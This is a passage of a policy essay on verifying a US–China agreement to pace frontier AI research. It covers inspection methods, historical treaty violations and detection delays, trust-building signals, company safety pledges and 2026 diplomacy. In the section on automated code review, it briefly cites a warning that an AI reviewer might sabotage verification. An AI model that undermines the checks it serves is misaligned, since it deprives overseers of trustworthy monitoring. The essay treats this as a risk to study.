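*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) questions the assumption that the team with even the slightest advantage is certain to win. It finds that when chance also affects the outcome, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, which can outweigh the extra risks that closely matched rivals take. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead is very likely to decide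 the race, which is also when a secret advance is most tempting.

Neither model includes an agreement, so the results apply most directly to a race that starts after a pause collapses. A country that had learned from inspections that its rival was only weeks behind would have more reason to neglect safety in that race. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country has kept to the limits, and as little as possible about how good its models and methods are.

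Inspections cannot completely separate evidence of compliance from information about a country's capabilities. A finding that a country has stayed below a capability threshold also reveals an upper limit on what its models can do. Governments also need a rough idea of the gap between them to judge how long they would have to respond to a secret advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also interfere with building trust.

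### Inspections that report only a verdict

Several proposals apply the idea behind the missile sensor to AI, so that the inspecting country learns whether its rival is complying without seeing the underlying material.

| Method | What the inspecting country learns | Main weakness | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Which code breaks a rule | Either side might manipulate the reviewer | Commercial tools find bugs and security flaws; a treaty version needs development |
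| Chips that attest to their workload | That records match the work the chips did | The owner might tamper with the chips | Some security features exist, with known flaws |
| Jointly trusted data centre | The results of agreed tests | A breach could expose both countries' secrets | Proposed |
| Host-supervised interviews | Answers to the questions the host allows | Witnesses may fear their own government | Treaty precedent for interviews |

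Even the compliance-only reports of Scher's automated code review can reveal information, because a rival that reads of a laboratory's new training algorithm learns that one exists. Choosing the reviewer is also difficult. The host will worry that a reviewer supplied by the inspecting country copies secrets, and the inspecting country will worry that one supplied by the host overlooks violations. Both countries could examine the reviewer beforehand, but Scher warns that the AI itself might try to sabotage verification.

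Attesting chips reveal less, because they can give inspectors cryptographic commitments instead of the code and data. Harack and colleagues would check those commitments in a jointly guarded data centre. This would keep foreign inspectors from reading the code, but it would also put both countries' secrets in one building. In 2026, IFP was still recommending that the American government and industry build prototypes, hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre.

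Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could supervise interviews to guard against misconduct by inspectors. A supervisor could stop a question about trade secrets or an attempt to recruit the researcher as a spy. But a researcher who knew of a violation would then have to reveal it in front of the government that might have ordered it, so this arrangement protects secrets mainly by making the interview less informative.

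An independent monitor could in principle learn everything and reveal only whether a country had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations and to keep out their rival's spies. The CIA used United Nations inspections in Iraq to spy, which shows why a government might doubt that a monitor could keep spies out.

Only the missile sensor and the interviews have precedents in arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit, but that does not show that supervised interviews would expose secret AI research. Confidential computing is already in commercial use, though its known flaws cast doubt on whether it would suit a treaty between rivals.

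If the technical methods worked, inspectors at declared sites could detect as much while exposing less, which would make the trade-off much less severe. In the calculation above, cutting L from 1.5 to 0.2 would lower the required chance of detection from 100 to 35 per cent. Undeclared sites would remain a problem. To look for a hidden data centre, inspectors may have to enter military bases, where they could see many other things, and software that reads code cannot help until they find the computers.

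Safer inspections would also make a refusal easier to interpret. In the earlier example, a rival has a 25 per cent chance of being a cheat after one alarm. Suppose a guilty government refuses inspection 90 per cent of the time. If an innocent government refuses half the time to protect its secrets, a refusal raises the chance of cheating only to about 38 per cent. If safer methods reduced innocent refusals to 5 per cent, a refusal would raise that chance to about 86 per cent, enough to justify a restart with Gan's payoffs. The American officials who took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons reasoned as if innocent governments rarely refuse.

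## Cheating and detection under earlier treaties

Those American officials had grounds for suspicion. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had built a secret nuclear programme while international inspectors found nothing wrong at the sites it had declared. Iraq's programme is one of four cases in which a government or its companies broke a treaty, or are accused of breaking one, and enough is known to examine what they gained and how others found out. The four treaties ranged from one with no inspections to one that stationed inspectors outside missile factories.

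### Soviet biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A few months before the convention was signed in 1972, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

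The military gain was smaller than those numbers suggest. The Soviet sprayers and bomblets built to spread the agents could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska. The stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains in 1990, after almost two decades of work on genetic engineering.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains the decision partly by distrust. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and let American and foreign journalists watch it destroy them. But a Soviet delegation that toured a former weapons site in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew this was false, but exaggerating threats helped secure funding for weapons. Scientists had a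 similar motive. Former weapons scientists said Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, promoted biological weapons mainly to win influence and money for his field. A government that openly stops AI research could face the same problem, because its rival's laboratories would have a reason to report that the research was continuing.

The first strong evidence of cheating came from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed scores of people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. In a secret *Intelligence Assessment*, which the State Department later published, American analysts concluded that the facility very probably still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented, because the accident pointed to stocks of anthrax but didn't prove current production. When the United States made its suspicions public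 in 1980, some allies and independent experts called the evidence thin, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed the intelligence for the CIA, also doubted it, according to the National Security Archive. In 1992, 13 years after the accident, Meselson led a team to the city to map where the victims had been. The map provided convincing evidence that the anthrax came from the military site, because most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it.

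The director of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory defected to Britain in 1989 and confirmed that the programme existed (Leitenberg dates the defection to October, Zilinskas to March). British and American officials pressed Moscow to close the programme up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it, and Kremlin papers made public by Hoffman (2010) show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but the officials who had run it kept their posts. Talks on access to the military laboratories failed in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

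Like AI research, the Soviet biological weapons programme used the same equipment and skills as legitimate science, and people were the best source of evidence. The programme needed staff at dozens of sites, yet it ran for 14 years before one of its directors defected. An automated AI programme would have far fewer people who could defect. It might also need much less time to gain a decisive advantage, which the Soviet Union never came near during those years.

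### Iraq: inspectors who saw only what it declared

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to make nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. In practice, inspectors visited the sites where Iraq had declared such material, chiefly the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They counted the reactor fuel about twice a year and found none missing. From about 1982, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for bombs, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter.

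One of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium used calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had built during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Foreign analysts were watching for purchases of more modern equipment. Monitors of AI research could make a similar mistake if they looked only for large clusters of the newest chips, since a cheater might use a slower method that nobody was watching for.

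Iraq lost the Gulf War before it had a bomb, and the United Nations Security Council then made it accept inspections anywhere in the country. A defector told American officials about the calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the machines away, while Iraqi guards fired into the air to stop the inspectors. Even these inspections missed a crash programme, started in 1990, to make a bomb out of the reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking. Iraq admitted this only in August 1995, after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected.

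Iraq gained experience and a partly built nuclear industry by cheating, but the IAEA later reported no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own methods. The IAEA supervised the destruction of what remained. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium.

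The inspectors had been right about the declared fuel, but checking it could not reveal the calutrons a few buildings away. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if inspectors verified every declared data centre but had no way to search for others. Inspected material also remains in its owner's hands, and under the crash programme Iraq planned to seize the fuel between two visits. A government could likewise switch its declared chips to forbidden research overnight, so how often inspectors look matters as well as where.

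A hidden AI project would differ from Iraq's nuclear program in the equipment it used and the evidence it left. Enriching uranium requires special machines and leaves uranium particles that a laboratory can identify years later. An AI project would use the same chips as a legal business, and once its staff had erased the records, no physical trace of the research would remain in the building.

### Russia's 9M729: a missile tested in two permitted ways

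The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country and visited listed sites at short notice. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, although the ban had no end date.

The United States accuses Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a cruise missile called the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, described how he believed Russia had done it. The treaty let a country test a missile intended for ships or aircraft at longer ranges from a fixed launcher on land. By his account, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test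 could pass as legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

According to Coats, the flight tests began in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and announced a violation in 2014. NATO as a whole did not endorse the finding until December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019, after giving the six months' notice that START also required. Russia has always denied the charge. It put the missile's range at 480 kilometres and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. Much of the American evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot fully check either account.

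If the American account is right, Russia gained a missile that is hard to find and can hit much of Europe. This added little to its overall power, since it already had long-range cruise missiles on ships, which the treaty allowed. The small stakes help explain why the United States could spend five years protesting before it withdrew. In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, a two-month delay in restarting research shortens the period of workable cooperation by about eight months.

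Splitting a violation into lawful parts would be easy in AI research. One team could develop a more efficient training method as part of a permitted safety project, and another could then use it in an approved training run. Inspectors who judged each project separately would approve both. Catching the combination would be harder than in Russia's case. Missile flights are few, and foreign radars and satellites can watch them, whereas AI agents can run thousands of experiments inside one building. The dispute is not evidence of whether inspectors would have caught the 9M729, because inspections had ended years before its first flight.

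### CFC-11: a gas that outsiders could measure

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals that destroy it. One is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Countries report their own production, and all were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 at remote measuring stations fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. They calculated from this slowdown that average emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 (±5,000).

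Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could slow the decline in CFC-11 without any new emissions, and computer simulations suggested that they might account for up to half of the calculated increase in emissions. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50 per cent, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause, because the share escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years. In Hawaii, pulses of CFC-11 had begun to arrive together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

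Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from nearby stations in South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in CFC-11 emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, because few regions have suitable stations.

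Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had investigated on the ground and reported in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* that 18 companies in 10 provinces had confirmed using the gas. The Chinese government then checked 19 foam makers. According to the group's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, officials detected CFC-11 at one, cleared 12 and kept six under investigation. They also found two illegal producers. Official inspections found far too little production to explain the emissions, so without atmospheric measurements the problem would have looked trivial.

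The companies cheated for a small gain. One company told investigators that a legal substitute cost about $150 more per tonne (McLaughlin, 2018). If one tonne of the substitute replaces one tonne of the illegal gas, using 100,000 tonnes of the illegal gas would save the whole industry only $15 million.

*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) dates the start of the rise in emissions to 2013. In 2019, the year after the discovery became public, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, back to their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall, with a wide margin of error. The unexpected emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes and will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by roughly 0.4 to 1.3 years. Exposure and enforcement probably caused much of the decline, though perhaps not all of it. Emissions from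 eastern China of two chemicals connected with CFC-11 production had already dropped around 2016 and 2017, before anyone had announced the problem.

This is the most encouraging of the four cases, and much of the success came from how detectable the gas was. Anyone with the right instruments could measure it without China's permission, and two independent networks of stations recorded the same change. AI research emits nothing comparable. A data centre gives off heat, but the heat is the same whether its chips are used to serve customers or to design a better model. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a sizeable physical footprint.

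The closest equivalent to the atmospheric record would be a test of finished models for gains that their declared resources cannot explain. Evaluators would start with a much poorer baseline than scientists had for CFC-11, and even that baseline was uncertain. Scientists know the chemistry of CFC-11 well, but they had expected its decline to speed up after 2002 and could not say why it did not.

The violators' motives differed as well. The Chinese government had little reason to protect foam makers who were saving $150 a tonne, so exposing them was almost enough to stop them. It would be harder to persuade a government to give up a lead in AI that it had ordered its own laboratories to build.

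### How fast discovery would have to be

With Gan's payoffs and a response window of 12 months, monitoring deters a secret advance if discovering one would take 31 months or less on average. Discovery took longer in all four cases. The last column of the table shows how often violations would be discovered within a year, assuming each delay is the average for that kind of violation.

| Case | Start of the violation | Discovery | Delay | Chance of discovery within 12 months |
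|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989, defection | 14 years | 7% |
| Iraqi enrichment | About 1982 | 1991, inspections after a war | 9 years | 11% |
| Russian 9M729 | Late 2000s | 2014, American announcement | About 6 years | 15% |
| CFC-11 | 2013 | 2018, atmospheric measurements | 5 years | 18% |

Deterrence in Gan's example needs 32 per cent. A single case is a poor guide to an average, and some of the dates are disputable. For example, American analysts suspected the Soviet programme within five years, and the United States complained to Russia privately a year before its public announcement. But even these discoveries would have been much too slow, and Gan estimates that the window for AI shrinks as a pause continues.

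The comparison is partly unfair to the older treaties, because nobody designed them to catch a violation within a year. Scientists measuring CFC-11 wanted to follow the ozone layer over decades. Monitors who expected cheating and were funded to look for it could probably work faster. The IAEA aims to detect within a month the diversion of material that could go straight into a bomb, such as fresh highly enriched uranium, but that goal applies only to material a country has declared.

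### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the other member has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no country has ever used this power.

Governments have suspected violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba has made accusations about the American base at Guantanamo Bay. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a coalition led by the United States launched air strikes on Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection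 instead.

A country that requests an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly accusing another country, and it may reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused looks innocent, even if it moved the evidence in time. The convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Chemical residues may well survive that long, but an AI laboratory could delete its experiment logs and copy its models elsewhere on the first day. Removing the chips would take longer, so inspectors would have a better chance of proving that a secret data centre existed than of proving what it had been used for.

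Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections as one way to locate AI chips. But if governments hesitated to request them, as they have over chemical weapons, even a strong right to inspect would do little to make timely detection more likely. The INF Treaty offers a more practical model. Each side had a quota of short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first, and could use them without alleging a violation. Visits were therefore routine, and finding nothing embarrassed no one. The quota covered only listed sites, though, and governments would find it much harder to accept routine visits to any building a rival chose.

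### What the record leaves out

These four cases are known because somebody discovered them, but successful cheating may never enter the record, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose investigators have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a hidden violation each year. Violations would then stay hidden for 20 years on average. After 20 years, however, a historian would know only about the 64 per cent that had been discovered, after an average delay of less than nine years. The historian would underestimate the true delay by more than half and might not suspect that the other 36 per cent existed.

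High rates of compliance are also misleading. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties, and that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity. They therefore preferred helping violators to punishing them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Such treaties need no enforcement, but compliance with them is little evidence of what would happen under a "deep" agreement, one that requires states to change their behaviour a great deal. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

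The Biological Weapons Convention shows how large this effect can be. The United States and Britain had given up their biological weapons before they signed, so complying required almost nothing of them. Most other members never wanted such weapons, but the Soviet Union did, and it ran the world's largest programme. If 95 of a treaty's 100 members have no interest in a weapon and two of the other five cheat, the overall compliance rate is 98 per cent, but the rate among the five states the treaty was meant to restrain is 60 per cent.

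The CFC-11 case fits Chayes and Chayes's account better. The violators were scattered companies that the government had trouble policing, and emissions returned to their earlier level after pressure without sanctions. Some breaches of an AI agreement would probably be similar, such as a start-up ignoring a limit on training. Scher speculatively estimates that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most companies and investors obey the law.

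Deliberate cheating by a government is the harder problem, and high compliance with other treaties is weak evidence that governments would not cheat on a pacing agreement. Companies in both the United States and China are already automating AI research and regard it as valuable. Each country would have to give up something it is already doing, which would make a pacing agreement "deep" in the sense that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe.

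## How distrustful parties could begin

Two governments that suspect each other of planning to cheat are unlikely to start with a deep agreement, but they could start with actions that show what each intends. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models how this might work. Some states in the model want to cooperate as long as the other does, and some would exploit a partner that cooperated. Each state knows which kind it is but can only guess about the other. A well-meaning state can show that it is well-meaning by sending a costly signal, an action that a would-be defector would lose too much by copying.

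The states in Kydd's model meet twice, and a state can signal that it is trustworthy by cooperating in the first, less important round. If the first round matters too little, a would-be defector also cooperates and waits to defect in the second. If it matters too much, even a well-meaning state will not risk cooperating. Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that Soviet forces would shrink by 500,000 troops within two years and that six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government that wanted only to defend itself could spare those tanks, but one planning to invade Western Europe would have needed them.

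### Why expense alone proves little

Gan's payoffs show why the choice of signal matters. Suppose one government has stag-hunt payoffs and would comply with a partner it trusted, while another has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and would cheat. Without trust, each races and gets 1.0. If a rival comes to trust them and pauses, the first government gets 2.5 and the second gets 3.2. The would-be defector therefore gains more from its rival's trust (2.2) than the complier does (1.5).

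A signal that requires the same sacrifice from both governments therefore cannot show which one will comply. Both will send it if the sacrifice is 1, and only the would-be defector will if it is 2. To be informative, a signal must require a sacrifice of less than 1.5 from the complier and more than 2.2 from the would-be defector. Spending billions on safety research fails this test because the money is worth the same to both. Moving spare chips into monitored data centres is a better signal, because a government that means to pause has little use for those chips, while one planning a secret advance would lose the means to carry it out.

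### Small steps and matching promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who have each promised to make a large donation if the other does too. Each is tempted to hold back once the other has paid. If they divide the donations into small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum.

Small steps limit what a government can lose, but they do little to expose a partner that is waiting to defect. Suppose a step is worth 5 per cent as much as the full agreement. A would-be defector gains about 0.04 by cheating on it and gives up the chance of winning 2.2 later. It will therefore comply, so the steps have to become more demanding before compliance is much evidence of good faith.

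A government can also make a promise that holds only as long as others do the same. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Foreign stations could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, so each country could tell whether the others were testing there.

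A government that promises to comply only if its rival does avoids the worst outcome, complying alone (S). If the rival matches, both get C, and if it doesn't, both race and get R. A government with stag-hunt preferences would no longer need to be two-thirds sure of its rival before signing. But this works only if it can tell whether its rival has matched. A country that announced a pause and continued in secret would appear to have matched, so matching promises make an agreement easier to start but no easier to enforce.

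### A sequence for pacing AI research

The sequence below combines these ideas. Neither government has proposed it, and the percentages are invented to show the arithmetic. At the start, a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival would comply with an agreement it trusted. Each step binds a party only if the other takes the same step within 30 days.

| Month | Step | A complier would take it | A would-be defector would take it | Confidence afterwards |
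|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report serious AI incidents and compare safety tests | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| 6 | Build a test data centre together and try to defeat its monitors | 90% | 80% | 44% |
| 12 | Declare all AI sites above 10 megawatts and admit visitors to a sample | 85% | 50% | 57% |
| 18 | Send new chips only to monitored sites, admit resident auditors and halt named automated research for 60 days | 80% | 25% | 81% |

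The first two steps barely affect confidence, because a would-be defector gives up almost nothing by taking them. But they provide the contacts and equipment needed for the later steps. Only the last step raises confidence above the two-thirds that a stag hunt requires. A refusal at that step would lower confidence from 57 to 26 per cent.

The halt is short so that the leader would keep most of its lead even if the follower cheated. Under Gan's assumptions, a follower six months behind that cheated for all 60 days would close only about 30 per cent of the gap. If the halt succeeded, the parties could replace it with a longer limit that they renewed every three months. For the longer limit to work, any party whose payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma would have to face at least a 32 per cent chance of timely detection, even if confidence were high.

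### What the leader and the follower fear

A party that is ahead fears that it will lose its lead if it slows down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policies imply that a larger lead is always better. A government that thinks this way will never feel safe slowing down.

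Part of the difficulty is that measurements of the lead differ. IFP puts it at about eight months. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Both figures can be right, because the difference in scores shrinks as models approach a test's maximum, even if the follower is still as many months behind.

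A follower fears that an agreement will keep it in second place. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing would weigh the competitive effects of Amodei's plan as well as its safety benefits, because the plan pairs pacing with measures to block chip sales to China and stop distillation. IFP's proposals have the same difficulty, because they combine talks with China on managing risk with tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. Such controls would give the leader more time to respond to a secret advance, but they would also give the follower reason to believe that the leader wants the gap to be permanent.

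Under Gan's formulas, an agreement that freezes the gap between the parties makes the follower harder to deter from cheating. Suppose the leader would have 80 per cent of the control both under an agreement and in a race. The follower's payoff would be 1.42 from complying, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 0.28 from a race. Deterring it would take a 61 per cent chance of timely detection, compared with 32 per cent if control were split evenly. The leader would not need to be deterred, because its payoff from complying would be 3.58, more than it could get by cheating.

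Shared benefits could make the follower less tempted to defect, depending on when it receives them. In the table, the leader is assumed to provide something worth 0.85 to the follower and to lose the same amount itself.

| When the follower receives the benefit | Chance of timely detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| No benefit | 61% |
| At the start, with no way to take it back | 61% |
| During the pause, unless inspectors catch it cheating | 47% |
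| At the end, if it has complied | 32% |

A benefit given at the start does not deter the follower from cheating, because the follower keeps it either way. A benefit given at the end deters cheating most, but the follower has to trust the leader to deliver it. The leader would also have some reason to cheat, since its payoff from complying would fall to 2.73. One solution is for a third country to hold the benefit during the pause, perhaps as chips in a data centre that neither party controls.

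Chips may be less attractive to China than American negotiators assume. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the most advanced they can get under licence, while China tries to build its own. Negotiators could also offer safety methods, tools for defending computer networks and access to medical discoveries made with AI.

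Unequal limits would address the follower's fear more directly. Both countries could accept the same capability ceiling, set at the leader's current level, so that the leader stopped at once and the follower continued for a while. Letting the follower close the whole gap would be risky, because secret advances are hardest to deter when the two countries have nearly equal capabilities. If the follower closed half the gap, the response window at the start of a pause would fall from 12 months to 8.2 in Gan's model. Monitoring would then have to produce 0.047 findings a month instead of 0.032, which the countries would still be willing to pay for.

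Setting a restart date in advance would assure the follower that the freeze is temporary. To avoid a rush at a single end date, the parties could schedule only a small first increase in the limits and make later increases depend on inspections. Amodei favours limiting speed over stopping completely. In AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little. He thinks even a speed limit would be harder to agree on than a ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, or a requirement to test models before release.

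### Promises by companies

Companies have a similar incentive to race, but a government can force all the companies in its territory to follow the same rule. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be possible now, without new technology, because companies can expect legal action if they break the law. The promises AI companies have made so far were not backed by the threat of legal action.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge could have required Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. The new policy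 is easier to believe because it requires less. But it protects least when competitors are close together, which is when they have the strongest incentive to take risks.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to that of employees, so they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, depends on coordination among companies in democratic countries. Amodei says some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

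Anthropic was willing to let outsiders watch it before its competitors did, but it made limits on speed depend on others. Embedded evaluators are a fairly good signal in Kydd's sense, since a company that planned to break its own rules would lose more by letting evaluators in than an honest one would. The signal is weaker if the company decides what the evaluators can see. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If companies hesitate to share secrets with evaluators in their own country, they will be far more reluctant to admit a rival government's inspectors.

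Amodei's motives are hard to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Such a company might welcome rules that preserve its lead. But financial pressure can make companies speed up. Zhao notes that Chinese companies that need to show investors growth have reason to release products faster, while those that cannot afford enough computing power may have to delay training.

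In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise has the same weakness as the 2023 pledge, because the company would decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

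Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, Zhao told The Indian Express, but the rules mainly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. The rules give outside evaluators no continuing role while a laboratory develops a model. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names self-improving models as a risk and asks developers to check safety during training, but it has no legal force. An agreement between the two governments would therefore require each to pass rules for its own laboratories first.

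### What the two governments have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had publicly agreed to slow any AI research.

These commitments resulted from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use nearly the same words. The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

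Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has said what counts as an incident or what a warning would contain. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for passing reports on. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. A channel like this could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would do little to verify a pause, because a government that was cheating would not report itself.

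According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

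Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement mentioned this agreement, and TechRadar reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both governments honour the agreement, it limits how they use AI but not how fast they develop it.

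The American and Chinese governments have publicly objected to pacing on different grounds. Trump rejects limits in principle. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and in September he said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China has objected to the way Americans present the issue. When Reuters asked China's foreign ministry on 14 September about the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, a spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads this as a response to the framing, and thinks it leaves open China's position on any particular limit. The state-run *Global Times* was harsher. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes it as calling the proposal an attempt to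 curb China's AI development and keep American dominance.

Some specialists doubt that the talks can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at a Brookings Institution event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework. He said the countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

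The military talks had moved slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. By 3 December, days before a fourth meeting between the presidents, the two armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### Preparations that need little trust

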